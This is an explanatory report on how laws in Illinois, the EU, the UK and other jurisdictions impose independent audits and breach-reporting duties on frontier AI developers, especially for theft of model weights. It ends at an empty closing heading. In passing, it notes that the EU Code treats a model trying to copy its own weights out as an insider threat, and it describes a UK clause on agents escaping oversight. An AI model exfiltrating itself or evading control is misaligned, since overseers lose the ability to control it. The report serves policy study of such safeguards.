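# Independent audits and breach notification for AI developers

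## What do audits and breach notification mean for an AI developer?

The companies that build the most capable AI systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, keep them on servers that outsiders cannot inspect. Customers, governments and the public have mostly had to rely on what these companies choose to publish about their own security. Lawmakers have begun to impose two duties on them. An audit duty requires a developer to let an independent reviewer examine its records, controls and practices. A breach-notification duty requires it to tell an authority, or the people affected, when someone gains unlawful access to its data or systems. Both duties have long histories in other fields, such as company accounts and personal data.

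The American rules apply to developers of frontier models, which are general-purpose models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. The heavier duties apply only to companies above a size threshold, which the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets at $500 million in annual revenue. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) report in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that Illinois became the first state to require independent audits when its governor signed the act on 6 July 2026. The audits do not start until 1 January 2028.

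### Model weights

An AI model of this kind consists mainly of a very long list of numbers. During training, software adjusts the numbers step by step until the model turns inputs into useful outputs. The finished numbers are called the model weights, and anyone with a copy can run the model.

The American research organisation RAND (2024) singled out the weights because they hold the results of all the expensive work on a model in one file. A rival needs chips, training data and research to produce them from scratch. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both older models. A thief needs only the model's architecture and the computing power to run it. RAND priced that computing power at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The thief may be able to infer the architecture,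 which is the structure the weights fit into, from the weights themselves.

Stealing weights means copying them, so the developer still has its own file and sees nothing missing. A bank can cancel stolen card numbers and a company can reset stolen passwords, but a developer cannot take back or disable a copy of its weights, which works on any sufficiently powerful computer with no link to the developer. Nor can it block users of the copy or watch for dangerous requests, as it can on its own service, and anyone who has the copy can make more. RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, and cited press reports about a Meta model in March 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in January 2024.

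The weights of a frontier model take up terabytes, which in RAND's view makes unauthorized copying easier to monitor or prevent. Moving two terabytes at one gigabit per second takes about four and a half hours, so a company could interrupt the transfer if it has an alarm and somebody responds in time.

### Security practices and access logs

"Security practices" covers everything a developer does to keep model weights secure. The Illinois act requires a large developer to publish a frontier AI framework, a document on how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. The framework must also describe how the developer secures unreleased weights against unauthorized modification or transfer "by internal or external parties". Internal parties matter because employees and contractors already have access that an outside attacker would have to gain. The European Union's Code of Practice, which developers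 can sign to show that they meet the EU's AI Act, also treats protection against insiders as a minimum. Kodama and Chen (2026), in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, point out that the Code counts the model itself as an insider threat if it tries to copy its own weights out.

These practices are fairly routine in daily work. The company vets staff, divides its network into segments so that an intruder in one part cannot reach the next, and gives each person only the access their job requires. It may also run an insider-threat programme, which looks for warning signs among people with legitimate access. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) describe such measures for protecting research know-how. They consider know-how harder to contain than weights, which can stay on a few secured servers, because it also exists in conversations and in people's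 heads. RAND adds a measure that suits weights in particular. Most people who use a model never need to read the raw file, so the developer can put it behind an interface that returns the model's answers but not the weights themselves.

An access log is a record of who or what opened, copied or changed a file or system, and when. A typical entry lists the account, file, action and time, and perhaps the amount of data. Many of the accounts belong to software, such as training jobs and backup tools. A log does not block access, and it helps only if it covers every route to the weights, an intruder cannot edit it, the company keeps it long enough, and a person or an automatic alarm monitors it.

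### Four kinds of outside check

People use "audit" loosely for several different checks, and a company can do well on one of them while failing another.

The most familiar kind of audit tests a model's behaviour. An evaluator gives the model tasks and records what it does, for example whether it helps with a weapon or carries out a cyberattack. Signatories of the EU Code must generally bring in independent external evaluators for a new frontier model, and the Code recommends giving them at least twenty business days of access before release. Such a test does not show who can copy the model's weights. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that testing a model alone cannot settle whether a company is safe or secure, because risk also comes from the company's hardware and governance, and a model can cause harm even if it never reaches a customer.

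In a compliance audit, the reviewer compares what the developer did with what the law or the developer's own framework requires. The Illinois auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied", describe any material deviation and assess the company's internal controls. The weakness of such an audit is that the developer writes much of the standard. The Illinois act requires a framework to address ten topics, including weight security, but does not specify how strong that security must be, so a developer can pass by meeting weak commitments.

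An adequacy assessment addresses that weakness by having the outsider judge whether the safeguards are good enough. The clearest legal text for it is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that is not yet law. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported on 29 November that the bill was under revision and its new full text had not been published. The July version would require large developers to undergo an annual compliance audit. Very large ones, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years, would also have to retain an independent verification organization (IVO), a private body licensed by the Commerce Department. The IVO would judge whether a developer's precautions are adequate to make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This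 is much harder to judge than whether a company followed its own document, and the bill supplies no method for doing so. Each licence applicant would propose its own benchmarks, subject to the department's approval.

Auditing a company is easily confused with testing its products. In the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an advocate from Fathom, which the advocate says developed the IVO idea, described independent verification under an earlier draft as a "crash test" of the products. That description fits a test of how products behave, but the July bill has the IVO examine the developer's framework, governance, monitoring and mitigation, which mostly means examining the company.

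Inspection by a public authority differs from the other three because officials carry it out under legal powers, and the developer neither chooses nor pays them. The European AI Office, which supervises the EU rules, can request information and access to a model to run its own evaluations. Kodama and Chen quote official guidance that developers outside the Code may face more such requests. Under the Illinois audit provision, officials instead receive a redacted report from an auditor the developer hired.

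### Six choices in a notification duty

A breach-notification rule has to specify which events count, what the company must know before the deadline starts to run, how long it then has to report, whom it must tell, what it must tell them, and who else may find out. The Illinois act specifies all of these.

What a developer must report depends mostly on which events the law covers. Illinois developers must report a "critical safety incident", and unauthorized access to model weights qualifies only if it results in death or bodily injury. The same condition applies to modification of the weights and to exfiltration, the unauthorized copying of data out of the systems meant to hold it. The July text of the FRONTIER Act drops the injury condition, so unauthorized access alone would count. Under the Illinois wording, a developer whose weights were stolen would not have to report the theft on that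 ground until somebody was hurt, and then only if the harm could be traced to the stolen copy.

In Illinois, the reporting period starts when the developer learns "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. Requiring reports on mere suspicion would produce earlier reports but more false alarms, while waiting for confirmation would let a slow investigation delay the report. An Illinois developer then has 72 hours to report, or 24 if it discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury, while California allows 15 days for most incidents. Short deadlines lead to first reports with little detail, which is presumably why Illinois lets developers file amended ones.

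The reports go to the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general, and in the 24-hour cases to the appropriate police or safety authority. Personal data laws often also require notifying the people whose records leaked, so that they can protect themselves. When model weights are stolen, anyone could eventually be a victim, so there is no specific group to notify and the authority's role is larger. Yet the reports need only give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, and a "short and plain statement" of what happened. An official would not necessarily learn from them how the intruder got in. The EU Code calls for more from signatories, including the root cause and the chain of events.

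Illinois exempts the reports from public-records requests, though officials may pass them to the governor, the legislature or the federal government. From 2029, the agency must compile anonymized information about incidents each year. Confidentiality makes it easier for a company to be candid and avoids publicizing a vulnerability that hasn't been fixed, but another developer with the same vulnerability may learn of it late.

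### Why lawmakers pair the two duties

Earlier frontier AI laws relied on documents that developers write and incidents that they report themselves. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) identifies independent verification as the new element in Illinois. Breach notification needs verification more than most duties do, because it works only if the developer notices a breach and then admits it, and a company with poor detection will have less to report than a careful one. An auditor can check whether the company can detect breaches. But audits are only occasional, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading "within days or weeks". They want periodic audits combined with extra reviews after serious incidents and continuous automated monitoring.

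A hypothetical case illustrates how audits and breach notification serve different purposes. An auditor finishes a developer's annual review in January. On 9 March, a contractor's account meant for maintaining storage servers is used to copy a weights file to a machine outside the company. The next audit does not begin until the following January.

If an alarm sounds and an employee reads the log, the developer learns of the theft within hours. Under a rule that treats unauthorized access as a reportable breach, the authority learns of it within days. Notification can let police look for the thief before more copies spread and give governments time to prepare for misuse of that particular model, though it can't recover the stolen file. The auditor has no role in the response in March, but an auditor who had asked in January why a maintenance account could read the weights might have prevented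 the theft.

Now suppose nobody reads the log. The notification clock doesn't start, and the developer breaks no reporting rule by saying nothing. The next auditor may find the entry ten months late, but if the company deletes its logs after ninety days, the entry will be gone by June. If the auditor does find it, the developer learns of the breach, which starts the clock and leads to a notification.

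The worst case is when an employee notices a breach and the managers don't report it. A notification duty makes their silence unlawful, but someone still has to discover it. A later auditor might do so by comparing the company's internal incident records with the reports it filed. In Illinois, the managers might not have broken any reporting duty if nobody has been injured yet.

The Illinois act also links its audit and incident-reporting duties only loosely. The annual audit covers compliance with the section on frameworks and transparency. That section requires the framework to describe how the developer identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, so an auditor can examine the detection process. The duty to report those incidents is in a different section, which the audit does not have to cover, and the audit provision does not require an extra review after an incident.

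## Which laws already let outsiders inspect data and computer systems?

Laws on privacy, cybersecurity, online platforms and banking let outsiders inspect companies' computer systems well before any legislature required audits of AI. Some let a regulator send its own staff. Others require the company to hire an auditor, or let an authority order a report from an outside expert. Public auditors often have their own right of access to government bodies' systems. These arrangements differ most in who picks the examiner and whether anyone outside the company sees the findings.

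### Inspection by the regulator

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs the handling of personal data, gives every national data protection authority the same investigative powers. Under Article 58, an authority can carry out "data protection audits" and order a company to supply any information it needs. It can also obtain access to all personal data, and to premises and equipment, within the limits of EU and national procedural law. The powers cover both controllers, the organisations that decide why and how to use personal data, and processors, which handle it for them. Privacy-regulation.eu's *Article 58 EU GDPR "Powers"* links the investigative powers to the regulation's higher tier of fines, which reaches €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is more.

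British law is more specific about what happens during an inspection. Under the *Data Protection Act 2018, Section 146* (2018), the Information Commission, the UK's data protection regulator, can serve an "assessment notice" on a controller or processor of personal data. The notice can require the company to let officials into named premises, direct them to documents and equipment, help them view information on its machines, give them copies and explain what they see. Officials may also watch the company process the data and interview people who do that work, if those people agree.

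The company normally need not comply with the notice until the period for an appeal has run out or, if it appeals, until the appeal ends. If the regulator gives reasons for urgency, the wait drops to seven days, which is still long enough for a system to routinely overwrite some access logs. The regulator can get in sooner only if it has reasonable grounds to suspect an offence or certain breaches of data protection law, explains the suspicion and stays out of private homes. Destroying or hiding material to keep it from the regulator is an offence, and ignoring the notice can bring a fine of up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover.

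Data protection authorities can inspect only when they find a link to personal data. The EU's NIS2 Directive, a 2022 cybersecurity law, covers the security of the computer systems behind important services, whatever data they hold. Member states had to adopt national laws to implement it by October 2024.

NIS2 divides the organisations it covers into "essential" and "important" entities. National authorities must have the power to make random on-site checks at essential entities, run security scans, and order regular security audits, as well as extra audits after significant incidents. They can also ask for the evidence underlying an earlier audit, so a company cannot satisfy them with a certificate alone. Authorities act on important entities only when they have some evidence or indication of a breach.

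The authority or an independent body can carry out a targeted audit. If an independent body does it, the company usually pays and the authority receives the results. The authority can then order the company to implement the auditor's recommendations by a deadline. If an essential entity ignores such orders, the authority can suspend its authorisation or certification, or have its chief executive temporarily barred from managing it. National law must also allow fines for failures in risk management or incident reporting, with a maximum of at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover for essential entities and €7 million or 1.4% for important ones. Obstructing an audit that the authority ordered after finding an infringement counts as a serious infringement.

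### Audits that the company commissions

Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, requires very large online platforms and search engines to hire and pay an independent auditor at least once a year. The auditor checks whether the company met its duties under the act, such as assessing the risks its service poses to society, and whether it followed any code of conduct it signed.

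The company must give the auditor "all relevant data and premises" and answer questions. The detailed audit rules extend this to IT systems, data storage and explanations of how algorithms work. An auditing firm cannot take the job if it sold the company related services in the previous twelve months, and it cannot sell the company such services for twelve months after the audit. It also cannot audit the same company for more than ten consecutive years or accept a fee that depends on the result.

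The report ends with an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. If the auditor could not examine something, it must explain why in the report. Unless the opinion is positive without comments, the company has one month to set out how it will respond. It may reject a recommendation if it gives reasons and describes any alternative steps. The report goes to the national regulator and to the European Commission, which enforces the act against the largest services. The public gets a version without confidential information. A company that blocks the audit risks a Commission fine of up to 6% of worldwide turnover.

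California chose a more private design. The California Office of Administrative Law's *Notice of Approval of Regulatory Action* (2025) lists new cybersecurity-audit rules, sections 7120 to 7124, under the state's consumer privacy act. They apply to businesses whose handling of personal information poses a significant risk to consumers' security. Faegre Drinker's *Cybersecurity Audits Under the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA)* lists three ways a business can meet that test: earning at least half of its revenue from selling or sharing personal information, processing the personal information of more than 250,000 consumers or households, or processing the sensitive information of more than 50,000 consumers.

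California's cybersecurity audit regulations let a company use its own employee as the auditor, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *California Adopts Regulations on Cybersecurity Audits*. The auditor cannot have helped to build or run the security programme under review, and the most senior internal auditor must report to an executive who has no responsibility for that programme. Findings must rest mainly on evidence the auditor has reviewed, not on the company's assertions, and the company must give the auditor any relevant information it holds on request.

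The finished report goes to the executives who oversee cybersecurity. Loeb & Loeb's *California Privacy Regulations Requiring Cybersecurity Audits and Risk Assessments* (2025) explains that the state's privacy agency receives only a written certification that the audit took place, due by 1 April of the following year. The filing therefore doesn't show whether the audit found serious problems. To find out, the agency would have to use its separate powers to audit the business or subpoena its records.

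*California's CCPA Cybersecurity Audit Rule Takes Effect* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, predicts that the required audit reports will become key documents in investigations and lawsuits after cyberattacks. It recommends that companies run a mock audit under legal advice before the first formal one. A mock audit gives a company time to fix problems, but it could also leave the worst findings in a file protected by lawyer-client privilege, while the official report describes the repaired system.

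New York's cybersecurity rule for financial companies (23 NYCRR 500) also allows internal auditors. It covers banks, insurers and other firms licensed by the state's Department of Financial Services, but only the largest must have independent audits. Every year, each covered firm either certifies to the department that it complied or admits that it did not. The department can ask to see the records supporting that statement.

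### Experts that an authority orders or appoints

Regulators often lack the specialists to examine a complicated system themselves. Since February 2026, the British regulator has been able to use an assessment notice to require a company to get a report from an "approved person", an expert the regulator has approved for the task. The regulator can specify the report's contents, form and deadline, and the company pays the expert's fees and expenses.

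Section 166 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 lets British financial regulators require a report on a financial firm from a "skilled person", such as an accountant or a technology consultant. The regulator can appoint the expert directly or approve the firm's choice. Anyone who provides services to the firm on the matter in question, including an outside supplier of computer systems, must give the expert reasonable help, and a court can enforce that duty by injunction.

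The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices unfair and deceptive business practices. It imposes outside assessments through consent orders, which are settlements with companies it has accused of breaking the law. A privacy or security order commonly lasts twenty years and requires an independent assessment every two years. The company hires and pays the assessor, often subject to the FTC's approval. A company that breaks the order faces civil penalties, which the FTC usually cannot seek for a first deceptive practice.

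### Public auditors

Government bodies also hold sensitive data, and their examiners typically have a standing right of access. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees the EU's own institutions. It can carry out audits, obtain personal data and other necessary information, and enter premises, under statutory powers that closely follow those in the GDPR (EDPS, 2019). These powers also cover processors, including private contractors that handle an EU institution's data. The EDPS chooses which bodies to audit through an annual risk-based plan, and it can also open separate investigations in response to complaints and press reports (EDPS, 2021). It can refer a case to the EU's Court of Justice.

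In the United States, Ohio's elected auditor of state audits public offices and can subpoena their records. Since September 2025, local governments there have also had to report cybersecurity incidents to the auditor, so the official who checks their controls also learns when those controls fail.

The table sets out how each power works. Turnover means the company's worldwide annual turnover.

| Power | Who examines | What they may see | Who gets the findings | What can follow a refusal |
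|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 58 | Staff of the data protection authority | Personal data, other necessary information, premises, equipment | The authority | Fine of up to €20 million or 4% of turnover |
| UK assessment notice | The regulator's staff, or an approved expert at the company's cost | Documents, equipment and data processing named in the notice; willing interviewees | The Information Commission | Fine of up to £17.5 million or 4% of turnover |
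| NIS2, Articles 32 and 33 | The national authority, or an independent body usually at the company's cost | Premises, systems, security policies, evidence behind earlier audits | The national authority | Binding orders and fines; for essential entities, also suspension of authorisation or a temporary ban on the chief executive |
| DSA, Article 37 | An outside auditor that the company hires | All relevant data and premises | The Commission, the national regulator and, in edited form, the public | Fine of up to 6% of turnover |
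| California audit rules | An internal or external auditor that the company picks | Relevant information the company holds | The company's executives; the agency gets a certification | Agency audit, subpoena, fines |
| New York financial rule | An internal or external auditor, at the largest firms | The firm's cybersecurity programme | The firm; the department gets an annual statement and can request records | Penalties from the department |
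| UK section 166 review | An expert whom the regulator appoints or approves | Whatever the regulator's questions require, with help from suppliers | The financial regulator | Fine, injunction or contempt proceedings |
| FTC consent order | An assessor that the company hires, often with FTC approval | The privacy or security programme that the order covers | The FTC, in some cases only on request | Civil penalties |
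| EDPS | Its own staff | Personal data, premises and equipment of EU bodies and their processors | The EDPS | Orders, suspension of data flows, referral to the Court of Justice |
| Ohio auditor of state | The auditor's staff | Records of public offices | The public | Subpoena, which a court can enforce |

### How required audits have worked

The best-known failure was at Facebook. A 2012 consent order required the company to have its privacy programme assessed every two years for twenty years. The accounting firm PwC assessed the programme for February 2015 to February 2017 and concluded that the controls were working effectively enough to give reasonable assurance that they protected users' information.

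In December 2015, during that period, Facebook learned that an app developer had passed users' data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm. Journalists reported the full story in March 2018, and Facebook estimated that up to 87 million people were affected. The app had collected much of the data, including data about the friends of people who installed it, through access that Facebook then allowed developers. An assessor could find the listed controls working while data left through access the company had allowed. PwC was also giving an opinion on Facebook's own description of its controls. An audit of an AI developer against a framework it wrote itself has the same weakness.

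The FTC responded in 2019 with a $5 billion penalty and a stricter order. The new assessor had to gather facts, take samples and run tests independently, and could not rely primarily on what Facebook's managers asserted. In May 2023 the FTC said this assessor had found several gaps and weaknesses in the company's privacy programme. Meta, Facebook's parent company, contested the FTC's case. This is one company under two orders with different assessors, so it can't prove that the new wording led to these findings, but it gives some support to California's requirement that auditors base their findings mainly on evidence.

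The first audit reports under the DSA came out in late November 2024, and many ended in a negative opinion. A negative opinion doesn't show how serious the failures were, because under the detailed audit rules a negative conclusion on any one duty makes the overall opinion negative. A company that failed on a minor transparency duty could receive the same opinion as one that neglected a serious risk. The findings on individual duties are more useful, but they concern matters such as advertising records and content moderation, so they are weak evidence on whether the same kind of auditor would notice an intruder in a company's servers.

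California's cybersecurity audit rules have no results yet. The first audits, for businesses with more than $100 million in annual revenue, cover 2027 and are due by April 2028. Businesses with revenue between $50 million and $100 million have until April 2029, and smaller ones until April 2030, according to Data Protection Report's *Getting ready for California's new cybersecurity audit requirements* (2026).

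### Which of these powers reach an AI developer

Data protection authorities can already inspect AI developers that fall under European or British data protection law. Training data often contains personal information, users type more of it into chatbots, and access logs that identify employees are also personal data. It is less clear whether model weights count as personal data. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, concluded that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous and that authorities must judge each case. If someone could extract personal information from a model, an authority would have grounds to ask how the developer protects the weights. Its purpose would be to protect the people whose data could be extracted, rather than to prevent a thief from misusing the model.

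ChatGPT is the first AI chatbot to be designated a very large online search engine under the DSA. The European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* (2026) announced the designation on 31 August and said OpenAI must meet the additional duties by January 2027. The threshold is 45 million average monthly users in the EU, and Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU* reports that OpenAI declared about 159.1 million for ChatGPT's search function.

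It is not yet settled how much of ChatGPT the auditors will see. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) argued in *Between search and platform* for treating it as a hybrid of a search engine and a platform. The Commission also calls it a hybrid service, but classed it as a search engine. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) expect audits of the search function and consider it an open question whether the chat function will ever be designated separately. They see a case for covering chat anyway, as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess. Besides the access it gives auditors and officials, the designation lets approved researchers request data from OpenAI to study risks to society.

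Even a broad reading of the law would limit the audit to ChatGPT's effects on its users and public debate. The Commission's list of risks includes illegal content, harm to minors, and threats to elections and public security. An auditor might examine how ChatGPT selects its sources without checking which employees can copy the model.

NIS2 would suit that question better, because it concerns the security of systems and not only of personal data. Its annexes cover cloud providers, data centres and online search engines, but do not list AI developers. A model developer such as Google may still be subject to it because it also runs a large cloud business. The DSA decision might make it easier to argue that ChatGPT is also a search engine under NIS2, though it does not settle the point.

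Any developer whose chatbot handles personal information from more than 250,000 California consumers or households would meet one of the state's tests for requiring a cybersecurity audit. Meta and Google are under long-running FTC privacy orders that cover users' information. The financial rules apply to licensed firms, so an AI developer would normally encounter them only as a supplier, for example when a skilled person reviews a bank that uses its model.

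An inspector's access may therefore depend on what the server held besides model weights. If the contractor's account in the earlier example could open users' conversations as well as the weights file, a data protection authority could demand the account's access log, and a Californian auditor would have reason to examine its permissions. If the server held only weights with no recoverable personal data, neither would have a clear basis to inspect the account, and the developer could withhold the log unless NIS2 or a law written for AI applied.

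## How do existing laws make companies report unlawful access?

Even an inspector with all the powers described so far needs to know that a breach has happened. Breach-reporting laws require the company itself to report it. Most general breach-reporting laws protect a particular group, such as people whose personal data a company holds, users of essential services, or investors. The theft of model weights may not directly hurt anyone in those groups, so a developer can be legally required to report a stolen customer list but not a stolen model.

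### Personal data

California passed the first American breach-notification law in 2002. A business must tell Californians when an unauthorized person has acquired their unencrypted personal information, or when it reasonably believes this has happened. The law defines personal information narrowly, mainly as a name with sensitive data, such as a Social Security number or medical record, or a login with its password. The law set no fixed deadline until January 2026, when it began requiring businesses to notify residents within 30 calendar days of discovering the breach. A business that notifies more than 500 residents must also send a sample of the notice to the state's attorney general within 15 days of notifying them.

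By 2018, all 50 U.S. states had breach notification laws. These laws differ in which data they cover and whether companies must notify a state official. Many let a company not report a breach if it concludes that the breach is unlikely to harm anyone.

Article 33 of the GDPR requires an organisation that controls personal data of any kind to report a breach to a data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. If the risk is high, the organisation must also tell the people affected. EU guidance treats an organisation as aware once it is reasonably certain that an incident has compromised personal data, which leaves time for a short investigation before the 72 hours begin. The organisation can send the authority details in stages. It must also keep a record of every breach, including those it decides not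 to report, so that the authority can check those decisions. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and requiring reports to the authority only for breaches likely to create a high risk.

Britain has kept the 72-hour rule. Companies now report to the Information Commission, which replaced the Information Commissioner's Office on 30 September 2026 (Stephenson Harwood, *Data And Cyber Update*, 2026).

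### Services and infrastructure

The EU's NIS2 Directive requires a covered company to send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report one month after that. An incident is significant if it causes, or could cause, severe disruption, serious financial loss or considerable damage to others. In the early warning, the company only has to say whether it suspects a malicious act and whether the incident might affect other countries. The final report must include the likely root cause.

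Manufacturers of digital products have had a similar timetable since 11 September 2026, when the reporting duties in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act took effect. They must report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, and severe incidents that affect a product's security, according to Mondaq's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026).

New York's rule for financial companies requires a firm to report a serious incident within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred, which may be well after the firm first suspects it. Serious incidents include those likely to materially harm normal operations and those the firm must report to another government body. The rule also covers incidents at suppliers if they affect the firm.

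The broadest American reporting duty, under the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), is not yet in force. The Act became law in March 2022, but Congress left the details to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). A covered company would have to report a substantial incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing that one had occurred, and a ransom payment within 24 hours. CISA estimated that its 2024 proposal would cover about 316,000 organisations in 16 sectors, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026).

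CISA has repeatedly missed deadlines for its final rule on reporting cyber incidents. Hunton's *CISA Plans to Finalize Cyber Incident Reporting Regulations in September 2026* (2026) reports that the agency missed the statutory deadline of October 2025 and then its own target of May 2026. It also missed the September target, and sent the rule to the White House for review on 1 October. MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026) reported that the rule was still under review on 11 November, with its final provisions and effective date unknown. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) gives early 2027 as the expected effective date. Until then, private companies not covered by other federal rules can use CISA's reporting form voluntarily. In November, the agency added more detailed questions to the form, including whether an insider was involved.

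CIRCIA would give CISA a way to pursue companies that don't report incidents. Infosecurity Magazine's *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules* (2026) describes CISA's new power to issue subpoenas and a proposed duty for companies to keep records about a reported incident for two years. That duty would stop a company from deleting its access logs after ninety days, but only for incidents it has noticed and reported.

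Britain is also rewriting its rules through UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025), which passed the House of Commons on 16 June 2026. MPs have since debated the Lords' changes, and ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* still described the bill as "upcoming" at the start of December. According to Felix's *Building a resilient nation*, companies would have to send an initial notification within 24 hours and a full report within 72, and tell customers about significant incidents. Fines could reach £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover.

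On 3 December, the British government announced plans for a separate duty to report ransomware attacks. Medium and large companies would have 72 hours from discovering an attack to report it, according to CNA's *Britain to ban ransom payments, tighten cyberattack reporting rules*. This duty is also still only a proposal, part of a planned National Security Bill, according to the Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware*.

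### Investors

Since December 2023, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, has required listed companies to publicly disclose serious cyber incidents. A company must describe the incident under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, the form for announcing important events between regular reports, within four business days of finding that it is material. An incident is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important.

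The period starts when the company makes its finding, not when the intrusion happens. The company must reach that finding "without unreasonable delay", but it can spend weeks working out what an intruder took. The US attorney general can postpone publication if it would seriously endanger national security or public safety.

The rule remains in force but may be changed or repealed. Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates* still lists it among the duties that will apply alongside CIRCIA. Five banking associations asked the SEC to repeal it in May 2025, arguing in part that early publication can help attackers. The SEC is reviewing its company disclosure rules almost line by line, and A&O Shearman's *The SEC's Public Company Agenda* (2026) expects the first final rules in early 2027. The firm's account does not single out Item 1.05.

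### When stolen weights would count

In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details about the design of its technology from employees' discussions. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models, so no weights were stolen. Executives told staff and the board, but not the public or the FBI. They reasoned that disclosure was unnecessary because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners, and they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. The New York Times reported the theft in July 2024.

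The table applies each law to an intruder who copies the weights and nothing else.

| Law | Event that creates the duty | First deadline | Who gets the report | Would weights alone count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California breach law | Someone acquires unencrypted personal information | 30 days from discovery | The people affected; the attorney general in larger cases | Almost certainly not |
| GDPR, Article 33 | Breach of personal data that may put people at risk | 72 hours from awareness | Data protection authority | Only if someone could extract personal data from them |
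| NIS2 | Significant incident at a covered company | 24 hours from awareness | National authority or response team | Yes, at some digital providers |
| New York financial rule | Serious incident affecting a licensed firm | 72 hours from determination | Department of Financial Services | Not normally |
| SEC Item 1.05 | Incident that a listed company finds material | Four business days from that finding | The public | If the loss matters to investors |
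| CIRCIA (pending) | Substantial incident at a covered company | 72 hours from reasonable belief | CISA | Probably, if the final rule covers the developer |
| UK bill (pending) | Significant incident at a covered company | 24 hours from awareness | Sector regulator and National Cyber Security Centre | Depends on who runs the data centre and on the effects |

NIS2 comes closest to covering the theft of model weights itself. In 2024 the European Commission adopted detailed rules, Implementing Regulation 2024/2690, for cloud providers, data centres, online search engines and several other digital services. Under Article 3, an incident at one of these companies is significant if it has caused or could cause the exfiltration of the company's trade secrets. Model weights fit the EU's definition of a trade secret well if they are secret and valuable and the company takes reasonable steps to protect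 them. Google is a cloud provider, so it could have to report a theft of its weights within 24 hours even if no service stopped and no personal data leaked.

The trade secrets have to belong to the covered company, but a corporate group may keep its cloud business in one subsidiary and its weights in another. A developer that only rents cloud capacity is not a cloud provider, and the provider it rents from would report on the provider's own secrets, not the developer's.

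CIRCIA could reach more developers. According to National Law Review, an incident can qualify under the proposal if it causes a substantial loss of confidentiality, even without an outage or injury. A copied weights file would seem to meet that test. Information technology is one of the 16 sectors, and the proposal also specifically covers companies that knowingly supply information technology to the federal government. But the proposed sector boundaries are based on official descriptions of each sector, many of them from 2015, long before anyone could have considered frontier developers. According to Mondaq, it is unclear how CISA will redraw those boundaries after complaints about their breadth.

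Some developers may already have a federal duty to report unlawful access under their defence contracts. Contractors that hold certain sensitive defence information must report cyber incidents to the Pentagon within 72 hours if the incidents affect that information or the systems that hold it. The duty could therefore cover a model kept on one of those systems but not the developer's main store of weights, if those weights are kept elsewhere.

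Item 1.05 applies to any developer that sells its shares to the public, including Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft. It has no list of protected data, so it covers model weights like anything else on the company's systems. But a company must report a breach only if it is material. The theft of a flagship model would probably be material to a company that earns most of its money from that model. A company with several hundred billion dollars in revenue from advertising or cloud services could more easily conclude that the theft was not material. The test measures harm to shareholders and does not directly account for what a thief could do with the model.

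The British bill would apply to data centres with a capacity of at least one megawatt, or ten megawatts if a company runs the centre only for itself, according to Mondaq's *Data And Cyber School* (2026). A developer that runs its own large data centre in Britain could therefore have to report. A developer that rents space might not have to, though regulators could designate some suppliers as critical.

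The Lords also added a clause about AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves. Miller, chief technology officer of an AI security company, describes the clause in *Cyber security* as letting the government gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an agent. When an MP asked the minister for an example, he said he might have to write to her. Miller points out that reporting near misses would remain voluntary. On Miller's description, the clause also would not apply to a human thief who copied the weights. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads the new powers much more broadly, as a way to inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world.

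A personal-data law may still force a developer to disclose part of what happened. If an intruder takes the model weights and the payroll file, state laws would require the developer to notify its employees. But the notices only have to describe the personal information involved, so the developer could comply fully without mentioning the model. Legislatures have written incident-reporting rules for frontier AI to close this gap.

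### Whether breach laws reduce harm

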